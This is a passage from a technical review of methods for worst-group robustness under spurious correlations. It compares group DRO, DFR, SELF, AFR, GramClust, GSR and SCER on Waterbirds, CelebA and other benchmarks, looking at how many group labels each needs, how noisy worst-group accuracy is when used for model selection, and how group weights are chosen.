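The EIIL row shows that a method's dependence on group labels can be hidden in its settings. Roburin and colleagues point out that EIIL and GEORGE, a method that guesses groups by clustering a network's features, use the settings that Sagawa and colleagues had found for group DRO with true group labels. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, describe GEORGE as working without any group annotation, which is true of the data it uses but not of where its settings came from. Most of the fixed settings in the last row of the table also come from earlier papers whose researchers had group labels.

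Garg and colleagues also list DFR among the methods that need group labels only for validation. However, DFR uses those labels to fit its last layer, which is a much heavier use than choosing a hyperparameter setting.

Recent papers still use group labels to select models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the best checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to avoid group labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) marks this dependence explicitly, with one symbol for labels used in training and another for labels used only in tuning and early stopping.

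### Can six labelled birds choose a model?

To test how many group labels SELF needs, LaBonte and colleagues gave early-stop disagreement SELF smaller and smaller fractions of the labels for choosing its settings, and gave DFR the same fractions for retraining its last layer. At 1%, SELF had 6 images with group labels on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA, and it kept more of its worst-group accuracy than DFR. The comparison favours SELF because it could still finetune on other examples with class labels, while DFR had to learn a whole layer from the few examples it was given.

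Qiu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AFR, using three ERM networks and three random subsets of the validation set. With 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation labels, or about five images, AFR achieved nearly all of its usual gain. DFR overfitted those images and did worse than ERM. When labels were scarce, AFR did significantly better than DFR on three of the four benchmarks, although DFR overtook it on CelebA as the number of labels grew.

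So few examples usually don't include every group. Each of the two waterbird groups makes up 11% of the Waterbirds validation set. Six images drawn at random have about a 19% chance of including all four groups, and five images have an 11% chance. On CelebA, 99 random photographs contain 0.9 blond men on average, and 40% of such samples contain none. If a sample contains exactly one, the measured accuracy for blond men is either 0% or 100%. A developer would need about 325 random photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one blond man.

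AFR probably did so well largely because of the settings that Qiu and colleagues searched. They tried values of $\gamma$, which controls how strongly AFR favours badly predicted examples, between 4 and 20 on Waterbirds and between 1 and 3 on CelebA. In their experiment without tuning, $\gamma = 1$ gave 72.3% on Waterbirds, no better than ERM, and $\gamma = 8$ gave only 61.0% on CelebA. Both values lie outside the range searched for that dataset. Tuning on the five birds therefore meant choosing among settings that mostly work, and a random choice might have done nearly as well. A developer with a new dataset wouldn't know the right range.

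Qiu and colleagues also turned off early stopping on Waterbirds and CelebA whenever they used only part of the validation set, because they found that AFR otherwise stopped too early. They presumably needed more labels than the five birds provide to notice this problem. But turning off early stopping lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, by 0.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 2.3 on MultiNLI, with $\gamma$ and the penalty still tuned on all the labels.

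These experiments are good evidence that SELF and AFR tolerate careless tuning. They don't show that a developer can measure worst-group accuracy with a handful of labels, so one who picks a model this way still won't know whether it works for every group. Qiu and colleagues expect the problem to grow with the number of groups. They had already merged the religions into one attribute for tuning on CivilComments because this gave more stable results.

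More labels don't help if a group is missing from the validation data, because nobody can select a model by its accuracy on that group. Tsirigotis and colleagues built a benchmark with this problem from photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects. Some combinations of shape and colour appear only in the test set.

### How noisy is a worst-group score?

Suppose a model classifies each member of a group correctly with probability $p$. Score each example 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the score and its square both have an expected value of $p$, and the variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Adding up $n$ independent scores multiplies the variance by $n$, and dividing the total by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$. The measured accuracy therefore has a standard error of

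$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that classifies 85% of blond men correctly, this gives:

| CelebA data | Blond men | Effect of one photograph | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the validation set | about 91 | 1.1 points | 3.7 points | ±7.3 points |
| Test set | 180 | 0.6 points | 2.7 points | ±5.2 points |

A three-point gap on half the validation set is a difference of about three men. If we measured two such models on separate samples, the variances would add, and the standard error of the gap would be 5.3 points with 91 men in each sample or 3.8 points with 180. A gap of two or three points would then be very weak evidence about which model is better.

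Testing both models on the same men gives a more precise comparison. If a few of the photographs happen to be unusually dark, they lower both scores, and the difference between the scores changes less than either of them. Let $b$ be the share of examples that only the first model gets right, and $c$ the share that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $b - c$, and its standard error is

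$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Only examples that exactly one of the two models gets right count toward $b + c$, so the standard error is smaller when the models' errors overlap more.

For example, suppose that one model is right about 157 of the 180 blond men in the test set and another is right about 152, a gap of 2.8 points. If the models were tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the gap would be 3.7 points. If they are tested on the same men and disagree on only 11, with the first right on 8 and the second on 3, the standard error drops to 1.8 points, which is still too large to rank them. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. Even in the best case for the first model, where it is right on all five men they disagree about, equally good models would produce a split that uneven 6% of the time.

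A table of accuracies doesn't contain $b$ and $c$, so a reader who compares two papers knows that the shared test set reduces the error, but not by how much. On CelebA, gaps of two or three points between published methods are usually too small to show which method is better.

Choosing the setting with the best validation score also exaggerates accuracy, because that score is partly luck. If ten settings all had a true accuracy of 85% and their errors were independent, the highest score on 91 blond men would average nearly 91%. Real settings are evaluated on the same photographs and make many of the same mistakes, so the exaggeration is smaller. Testing the chosen model on a fresh test set removes the exaggeration from the reported accuracy, but the model may still be worse than one that was rejected.

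Noise can make worst-group accuracy a poor criterion for selecting models. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) tested this on artificial data in which the solution with the lowest total loss is not the one with the lowest worst-group loss. Tuning by worst-group loss improved results for the worst group with 26,000 training points per run, but with 260 it sometimes left that group with a higher loss than tuning by total loss did. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found a similar problem in image datasets with many groups, where selecting by the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave better worst-group accuracy at test time than selecting by the single worst group.

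### Selecting on guessed groups

If proxy groups can replace group labels in training, they might also replace them in validation. Tsirigotis and colleagues use one biased classifier for both purposes:

1. Take a network pretrained without class labels and fit a linear classifier on its fixed features to predict the class. (On Waterbirds, they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.) As in CNC, the classifier's prediction $b$ serves as a guess at the spurious attribute.
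2. Train the final network with $\eta \ln \hat p(y \mid b)$ added to its score for each class $y$, where $\hat p(y \mid b)$ estimates how common the class is among training examples with prediction $b$, and $\eta$ is a setting. The added term accounts for the shortcut, so the network has less reason to learn it. At test time, drop the term.
3. Sort the validation examples by true class and biased prediction, and compute the final network's accuracy $A_{y,b}$ in each cell. With $K$ classes, the selection score is
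$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K} A_{y,b}.$$

This is a balanced accuracy, so a cell of 20 images counts as much as one of 5,000. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues used the lowest $A_{y,b}$ instead of the average.

The biased classifier must not be too accurate. If it got every validation example right, the cells for wrong predictions would be empty, and the score would reduce to accuracy by class. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this on small photographs in which each class usually appears with a particular type of image corruption. Across many settings, the correlation between the selection score and true group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 with the biased classifier described above and 0.69 with one trained end to end on class labels. The two 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, and a correlation of 0.82 still leaves about a third of the variance unexplained.

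Roburin and colleagues guess the groups from the look of the image in a method called GramClust. They briefly train a network on the classes, then compute a Gram matrix for each image,

$$G = \frac{1}{M}\,\phi^\top \phi,$$

where $\phi$ holds the network's features at $M$ positions in the image. The matrix records which features occur together but not where, so it captures texture and colour better than shape. Clustering these matrices gives guessed environments, and crossing the environments with the classes gives proxy groups. GramClust trains a classifier by group DRO on those groups. To choose settings, it assigns the validation images to the same clusters and takes the lowest accuracy on any proxy group.

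The table compares selection with and without true group labels. Logit correction is an earlier method that resembles the one by Tsirigotis and colleagues but uses true labels for selection.

| Method | Basis for selection | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit correction | True groups | 90.5% ± 1.1 | 88.1% ± 0.8 |
| Tsirigotis and colleagues | Class and biased prediction | 86.1% ± 1.5 | 86.5% ± 3.7 |
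| GramClust | True groups | 85.3% ± 1.1 | 77.9% ± 2.2 |
| GramClust | Clustered proxy groups | 85.3% ± 1.1 | 80.3% ± 1.9 |

The first two rows differ in training as well as selection, so we can't attribute the gaps of 4.4 and 1.6 points solely to giving up the labels. The second row does show that a method with no group labels at any stage can come within a few points of group DRO's 88.9% on CelebA in the same comparison. But its standard deviation over five runs is large, at 3.7 points, and a developer without group labels can't tell which runs went well.

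GramClust comes closer to a controlled comparison, and the settings selected with guessed groups do as well as the settings used with true groups, or better. But the guessed-group settings were chosen for GramClust itself, while the "true groups" version uses the same group DRO settings as EIIL and GEORGE, which Sagawa and colleagues had chosen for a different set of groups. The 2.4-point lead for guessed groups on CelebA, which amounts to about four blond men, is therefore poor evidence that they are better for selection.

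Labels may also have influenced GramClust's design. Roburin and colleagues compared the clusters from several network layers with the true backgrounds of the Waterbirds validation images. The layer they used for their main results matched best, at 93.4%. If this comparison guided their choice of layer, GramClust isn't entirely free of group labels.

Garg and colleagues use a proxy score for a narrower decision. Their method builds a tree of classifiers that repeatedly splits the training examples into "easy" ones, which the model gets right, and "hard" ones, which it gets wrong. To decide when to stop splitting, they sort the validation examples by the branch that the model predicts at the first split and take the lowest accuracy on any branch. They accept a deeper tree unless this score falls below the best so far by more than

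$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n_{\text{worst}}}},$$

where $p^\star$ is the best score and $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the size of the worst branch. This is the standard error derived above, multiplied by 1.96. With 91 examples and a best score of 85%, the rule tolerates a drop of 7.3 points, so it rarely stops because of noise but can miss a real loss of several points. Garg and colleagues report that their score closely tracks true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks. It isn't quite the same quantity, because it measures how many of the examples sent to a branch belong to that branch's class, whereas worst-group accuracy starts from the true class.

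### What a selection score can detect

A selection score is useful only if it changes when the worst group does worse. Suppose a new setting lowers accuracy on CelebA's blond men by 10 points and changes nothing else. The table shows how much each score would fall on the validation set. For the proxy groups, the calculation assumes that the biased classifier has the ERM error rates Liu and colleagues reported, and that the drop is spread evenly over the blond men this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong.

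| Selection score | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.1 points |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 0.3 points |
| Accuracy averaged over proxy groups | 0.7 points |
| Accuracy on the proxy group of misclassified blond people | 2.3 points |
| Accuracy averaged over true groups | 2.5 points |
| Worst-group accuracy, if blond men are the worst group | 10 points |

Proxy groups are much better than average accuracy, but they lose most of the signal because misclassified blond women outnumber misclassified blond men by more than 3 to 1. The proxy group would contain about 410 people, so at 85% accuracy its standard error would be 1.8 points, nearly as large as the 2.3-point fall. (Comparing settings on the same photographs would again reduce the error.)

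Average accuracy can still work for model selection if the validation set is balanced. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tested its method on Waterbirds with no group labels in training or selection. Choosing settings by average validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.9% for the standard version with group labels. But the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so average accuracy depends heavily on the groups where ERM fails. The paper limits its conclusion to validation data that represent the test distribution.

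*Rank2Replace* (2026) selects every model, including DFR, by the sum of balanced accuracy and macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class. Balanced accuracy usually means accuracy averaged over classes, as in the table's second row, so accuracy on blond men would barely affect it.

Selecting a model by a score unrelated to the groups can lower worst-group accuracy. In an experiment in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the selection rule chose the candidate with the highest value of an information measure among those within a validation-loss limit. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than with a matched continuation of training, but worst-group accuracy was 12.6 points lower (interval 3.7 to 21.6). The paper recommends leaving its correction off unless the developer has a group-labelled audit set or has fixed an information requirement in advance.

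## When are full group labels worth their cost?

A developer who has group labels for model selection already has enough to retrain a last layer with DFR, but Group DRO needs many more. CelebA is the best dataset for comparing how many labels the two methods need, since its groups stay very unequal in size even after class balancing.

### The label count on CelebA

The worst-group accuracies in this table come from the 2023 comparison by LaBonte and colleagues, who quoted group DRO's result from earlier papers.

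| Method | Group labels to fit the model | Group labels for model selection | Total group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 162,770 | 19,867 | 182,637 | 90.6% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 9,934 | 9,933 | 19,867 | 87.0% | 92.6% |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | 0 | 9,933 | 9,933 | 83.9% | 91.7% |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73.7% | 93.6% |
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.1% | 94.4% |

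The average accuracy in the Group DRO entry comes from a different set of runs, for which Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, list a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%. The DFR entry may overcount the group labels used for model selection, because LaBonte and colleagues list fixed settings for last-layer retraining, although they also count DFR among the methods that use group labels for this purpose.

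The benefit of additional group labels drops quickly. Going from class-balanced retraining to SELF takes about 10,000 labels and adds 10.2 points. DFR uses another 10,000 and adds 3.1 points. Group DRO then needs another 162,770 to add 3.6 points, or about 0.2 points per 10,000 labels. Those 3.6 points amount to six or seven of the 180 blond men in the test set, so sampling error could account for much of the difference. The original version of DFR reached 89.4%, which would reduce Group DRO's lead to about two men.

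The cost of group labels depends on the attribute. If an annotator could record a person's gender in two seconds, group DRO's labels would take about 101 hours and DFR's about 11. If each label took a specialist one minute, as it might for a subtle sign in an X-ray, group DRO's would take about 3,040 hours and DFR's about 330.

### How far known classes cut the search

DFR doesn't need most of its 9,934 retraining labels. In the experiment where LaBonte and colleagues varied the amount of worst-group data, the balanced CelebA set had only 92 photographs from each group, or 368 in all. They found these photographs using gender labels for the whole held-out set. Someone who already knows who is blond could find them with far fewer:

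1. Label the gender of every blond person in the held-out half. The full validation set has 3,056 blond people, 182 of them men, so half of it has about 1,528, including about 91 men.
2. Keep the men and a random 92 of the women.
3. Label non-blond people in random order until there are 92 of each gender. Just over half are women, so this takes about 195 labels.

The total is roughly 1,700 labels, about 83% fewer than 9,934. This total is calculated rather than tested by experiment, but the resulting set would have essentially the same makeup as the one that gave 88.7% in 2023. Searching the other half the same way for model selection would bring the total to about 3,400, less than 2% of group DRO's count.

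The saving depends on how rare the class is. The next table shows how many validation examples an annotator must check, on average, to find one from the smallest group.

| Benchmark | Smallest validation group | Searching everything | Searching its class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land (tied) | 9 | 2 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 109 | 17 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments with no identity mention | 21 | 2.4 |
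| MultiNLI | Entailments with a negation | 135 | 45 |

Knowing the class helps least on MultiNLI because its three classes are equally common, so it only cuts the number of labels needed to a third. If the Waterbirds validation set had the training set's proportions, finding each waterbird on land would take about 20 labels even with the class known.

A proxy could shorten the search further. At the error rates that Liu and colleagues reported in 2021, ERM would misclassify about 205 blond people in the held-out half, about 48 of them men. An annotator who started with these photographs would find a man in every four or five instead of every seventeen. But a reweighting set built only from these men wouldn't represent the group, because it would leave out the blond men ERM classifies correctly.

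Even 1,700 labels may be more than necessary. Nguyen and colleagues reached 87.3% in 2022 with about 990 randomly chosen group labels, which would include only about nine blond men.

### Where proxies match full labels

The table extends the comparison to all four benchmarks, using the four-group version of CivilComments. The second DFR row gives the figures that LaBonte and colleagues quote from earlier papers.

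| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.7% | 90.6% | 80.4% | 73.5% | 83.8% |
| DFR, LaBonte's version | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| DFR, earlier papers | 91.1% | 89.4% | 78.8% | 72.6% | 83.0% |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% | 81.7% |
| Class-balanced retraining | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% | 77.9% |

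On Waterbirds and CivilComments, where balancing the classes nearly balances the groups, class-balanced retraining does at least as well as group DRO. On CelebA and MultiNLI, it trails group DRO by 17 and 9 points. SELF reduces those gaps to about 7 and 3 points.

A stronger proxy uses a small number of true group labels. Spread spurious attribute (SSA), a 2022 method by Nam and colleagues, trains a model on the validation set's group labels to predict the training examples' groups, then runs group DRO on the predicted groups. In the results that Qiao and colleagues compiled, SSA's worst-group accuracy was 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA, 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on the 16-group version of CivilComments.

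SSA is a better baseline than DFR for judging full labelling, because it trains the whole network much as group DRO does with true labels. Compared with SSA, labelling the whole training set by hand added 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on MultiNLI, and made no clear difference elsewhere. SSA's result on CelebA also shows that the limit Qiu and colleagues found there in 2023 applies to proxies built from a class and a prediction, not to every guessed group. A model trained on real gender labels can tell blond men from blond women directly. PPA also nearly matched its own true-group version on CelebA.

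### Average accuracy and computing time

Improving accuracy on the worst group usually makes a classifier less accurate on typical data. On CelebA, DFR lowered average accuracy from 94.4% to 92.6%, which is about 360 more errors on the 19,962 test photographs. It classified about 77 more blond men correctly, so it must have made about 440 more errors on the other groups combined. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful the different errors are, which doesn't depend on the labelling method.

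Waterbirds appears to be an exception, since DFR raised average accuracy from 90.2% to 94.9% in the 2023 experiments. The average rises because the test set has balanced backgrounds, but it falls when weighted by the training proportions.

Full group labels can raise average accuracy even when they don't raise worst-group accuracy. In the table compiled by Qiao and colleagues, DFR and group DRO have almost the same worst-group accuracy on the 16-group CivilComments (70.1% and 70.0%), but group DRO's average accuracy is 89.9% and DFR's is 87.2%. On a test set of 133,782 comments, DFR would make about 3,600 more mistakes. Group DRO's average is also 1.6 points higher on CelebA, while DFR's is 0.7 points higher on both Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

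Last-layer methods take less computing time than group DRO because they can reuse one trained network for every setting, while group DRO has to train a new one each time. LaBonte and colleagues spent about $25,000 in computing credits on their research. They estimate that others could reproduce it for under $5,000, with most of that cost going to experiments that vary one factor at a time.

### Are equal groups the right target?

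DFR weights every group equally, but this doesn't guarantee the highest possible worst-group accuracy. Equal weights minimise the average loss across groups, and one group can still be much harder than the others. Hill and colleagues attribute most of last-layer retraining's success to better group balance. They accept that equal groups may not give the best possible result, but say the result is often close.

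A second reason for unequal weights is that a last layer learns from limited data. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) derived a weight that accounts for this. They analysed two unequal classes, not groups, but note that their framework could also cover groups. Their model assumes that each class's features are normally distributed around the class's own mean, with the same spread for both classes, and that training minimises a squared loss.

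Suppose the reweighting set has $n$ examples with $d$ features each, and write $\delta = d/n$. The minority class makes up a share $\pi_+$ of the examples and the majority a share $\pi_-$. The usual weight for a minority example is $\pi_-/\pi_+$, which gives both classes the same total. As $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, the weight that gives both classes the same error is instead

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

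Collecting the terms gives a form that is easier to read. If the classes have $n_+$ and $n_-$ examples,

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{n_- - d/2}{n_+ - d/2}.$$

The formula subtracts half the number of features from each class count before taking the ratio, which reduces the smaller count by a much larger fraction. With 800 majority examples, 200 minority examples and 200 features, the usual weight on each minority example is 4, but the formula gives $700/100 = 7$. The minority class then has 64% of the total weight.

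Solving the paper's equations for this example shows how much the choice matters. Each class mean is two standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes. The second column repeats the calculation with 350 features, where the formula gives a weight of 25.

| Treatment of the minority class | Worst-class error, 200 features | Worst-class error, 350 features |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 9.4% | 12.3% |
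| Discarding majority examples until the classes are equal | 9.1% | 26.1% |
| Usual weight of 4 | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Weight from the formula | 5.5% | 10.3% |

With 200 features, the formula's weight beats the usual one by less than 0.2 points, so Stromberg and colleagues' claim that it strongly outperforms seems too generous here. With 350 features, it does worse than the usual weight. They prove that their weight is optimal only if the minority class's error keeps falling as its weight rises. In the second column, that error instead rises from 9.1% to 10.3%, probably because the fit depends too heavily on a few examples. Equalizing the errors is then a different goal from minimizing the worst-case error.

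The table also suggests that discarding data is wasteful, which conflicts with Kirichenko and colleagues' results for DFR on CelebA. The theory doesn't include DFR's averaging over subsets or its $\ell_1$ penalty, which may explain the difference.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on real photographs by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-34. One task was to recognise straight hair, which appears in 21% of CelebA images. They set $d$ to three, the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the features' variance, rather than to the layer's full width, because most of its features carry little information. With 20 retraining images, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight produced a much lower worst-class error. With 1,000 images, the two weights are almost the same, and neither was the best in practice.

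The result therefore depends on how one counts the features. If the same arithmetic held for CelebA's groups, three effective features would reduce the count of 91 blond men by only 1.5. With all 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the formula would apply only if there were more than 1,024 blond men. The authors call their counting method a heuristic and leave a better one to future work.

### Choosing a weight for every example

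Qiao and colleagues avoid choosing group weights in advance. Their method, group-robust sample reweighting (GSR), uses group-labelled examples to decide how much weight each unlabelled example should have:

1. Hold out 10% of the training set and train a network by ERM on the rest.
2. Divide the group-labelled validation set into a target half and a model-selection half.
3. Fit a last layer on the held-out training examples, starting with equal weights.
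4. Estimate how a small increase in each example's weight would change the loss of every group in the target half.
5. Raise the weights of examples that would lower these losses and reduce those of examples that would raise them, paying more attention to groups with high loss. Refit the layer and return to step 4.

After 50 or 100 rounds, GSR keeps the layer with the best worst-group result on the model-selection half. GSR uses as many group labels as DFR but never trains the last layer directly on the group-labelled examples.

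Step 4 relies on an influence function, which estimates the effect of changing a weight without refitting the model. Let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted last layer and $w_i$ the weight of example $i$. At the best fit, the gradient of the total loss is zero:

$$\sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta) = 0.$$

(The small penalty on large weights adds a term that doesn't affect the argument.) If $w_i$ changes slightly, $\hat\theta$ must move to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to $w_i$ gives

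$$\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta) + H\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The effect on group $g$'s loss $L_g$ is then

$$\frac{dL_g}{dw_i} = -\nabla L_g(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

If this number is negative, giving the example more weight helps the group. A waterbird on land will usually help other waterbirds on land, because it makes the layer rely less on the background. The matrix $H$ accounts for how easily the layer can move in each direction. Without $H$, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.5% on Waterbirds and from 78.5% to 74.7% on MultiNLI.

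Each cell in the next table gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, with CivilComments in its 16-group version.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 70.0% / 89.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% |
| GSR | 92.9% / 94.9% | 87.0% / 90.9% | 78.5% / 79.8% | 71.7% / 85.9% |

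Equal groups look least suitable on MultiNLI, where GSR beats DFR by 3.8 points in worst-group accuracy and slightly exceeds group DRO, which uses group labels for the whole training set. However, GSR has the lowest average accuracy of the three. On CelebA, it does slightly worse than DFR on both measures.

In the best GSR models, minority groups gained weight and majority groups such as landbirds on land generally lost it, but the groups' total weights remained unequal. Weights also varied widely within each group, so the MultiNLI result is hard to attribute to group totals alone. GSR also selects among individual examples and trains on different data from DFR. The standard deviations that Qiao and colleagues report are small (0.6 points or less), but they come from five runs on the same held-out split, so they don't include variation between splits.

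GSR also suggests that a developer with a limited labelling budget may get more from a small, carefully checked set than from a large one of mixed quality. When Qiao and colleagues assigned the wrong class to up to 40% of the held-out training examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because GSR gave mislabelled minority examples weights near zero. The target labels remained correct in this test.

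The reweighting stage took under five minutes on Waterbirds and under eight on CelebA with one consumer graphics card. (The total listed for CivilComments, 882 seconds, is about twice what its 50 rounds should take at the listed 8.9 seconds each.)

### What the last layer cannot repair

All of these weighting schemes assume that the network's features contain the core feature, and that the spurious attribute is misleading in at least some examples. The first assumption often fails only partly. Qiao and colleagues removed every minority example from the data used to train the features, then retrained the last layer with minority examples available. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 32.6%, but DFR reached 89.1% and GSR 87.8%. On MultiNLI, ERM reached 9.0%, DFR 66.9% and GSR 74.2%. The DFR and GSR results are 4 to 8 points below those for features trained with the minority groups,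 so the features were worse but still useful.

The recovery on Waterbirds is less surprising given ImageNet pretraining, which can teach the network the core feature before it trains on Waterbirds. If a network hasn't learned the core feature from any source, retraining the last layer can't add it. More group labels would help measure this failure more precisely but wouldn't correct it.

The second assumption fails when the data contain no minority examples. Suppose every waterbird in the training and held-out sets appears on water and every landbird on land. A classifier that uses only the background is then perfectly accurate on both sets. Balancing the classes still leaves every bird on its matching background, a reference classifier has no mismatched birds to flag, and DFR has no examples for two of its four groups. LaBonte and colleagues expect their methods to underperform in this case.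 They point to methods that train several classifiers to disagree as much as possible, but report that those methods do worse when the correlation is only partial.

A small labelled sample can still reveal that a group is nearly absent. If an annotator checks 300 random photographs of blond people and finds no men, men make up less than 1% of such photographs, with about 95% confidence. The remedy is to collect photographs of blond men, since labelling more of the existing collection would mostly confirm that they are missing.

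### Training that changes the features

When the features are the problem, a developer has to train more of the network. Qiao and colleagues tried this with GSR on a small coloured-digit task, using a network of about 5,000 parameters. Worst-group accuracy was 81.2% with ERM, 91.2% with GSR on the last layer, and 94.1% with GSR on the whole network, which took about 80 times as long as the last-layer version. With an approximation of the matrix $H$ that needs less compute, whole-network GSR reached only 80.2%, losing the entire gain over ERM.

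For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, one round of the accurate method takes 18 hours, so 50 rounds would take more than five weeks. Storing $H$ explicitly would need about two petabytes of memory.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, from November 2025, describes a less costly approach called SCER. It trains the whole network with group labels and uses each group's average features to identify two directions. The spurious direction, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, compares groups with the same class and different backgrounds. The core direction, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$, compares groups with the same background and different classes. Training then minimises

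$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\,\mathrm{cor}(\beta, \Delta_{\text{spur}})\lVert\Delta_{\text{spur}}\rVert_\Sigma - \lambda_{\text{core}}\,\mathrm{cor}(\beta, \Delta_{\text{core}})\lVert\Delta_{\text{core}}\rVert_\Sigma.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}$ is the worst-group loss, $\beta$ is the vector of last-layer weights, and $\mathrm{cor}$ measures how closely $\beta$ aligns with a direction. The length $\lVert v\rVert_\Sigma = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$ uses the features' covariance $\Sigma$. In the two-feature example, the first added term penalizes both a large background weight and features that separate water from land. The second encourages features that separate the birds.

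The theoretical support is weaker than it looks because SCER's definition takes the absolute value of every coordinate when it compares two averages, which can change the direction of their difference. For example, a difference of $(1, -1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to it. The experiments are therefore better evidence. The table gives worst-group accuracies from the SCER paper, including those for ElRep, a 2025 method by Wen and colleagues that penalises the size of the final features.

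| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 66.8% | 63.7% | 82.6% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 70.6% | 85.6% |
| ElRep | 88.8% | 91.4% | 66.8% | 70.5% | 72.1% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 74.0% | 86.7% |

SCER's 12.6-point lead over group DRO on Waterbirds depends on a weak baseline, since other papers report about 91% for group DRO. On CelebA, its lead is 2.4 points over the group DRO result in the table, but only 0.8 over the 90.6% that LaBonte and colleagues quote. On MultiNLI, it scores below the 78.5% that GSR achieved using only the validation set's group labels, although the two papers trained their networks differently. ElRep matches SCER on CelebA but falls below ERM on MetaShift, so changing the features can hurt performance.

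A test on coloured digits better isolates the effect of SCER's added terms. When colour matched the class in 95% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% without either term and 72.8% with both. The advantage grew with the correlation, and at 99% SCER reached 56.0% while group DRO reached 38.7%.

Changing the features may also help when one group is missing. In another version of the digit task, one class appeared in a single colour during training, while the other appeared in both. Worst-group accuracy was 9.7% for ERM, 44.1% for group DRO and 59.6% for SCER. SCER probably improved accuracy because the features could still be compared across colours within the second class. That comparison would not have been possible if each class had appeared in only one colour.

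SCER can use inferred groups instead of human labels, but the evidence is limited. On coloured digits, where the groups inferred by EIIL matched the true ones for more than 95% of examples, SCER averaged 72.6% accuracy (standard deviation 5.5 points), while Group DRO on inferred groups averaged 68.2% (standard deviation 7.0 points). Proxies for the true groups are rarely that accurate on CelebA, where SCER's result still required a gender label for every training photograph.
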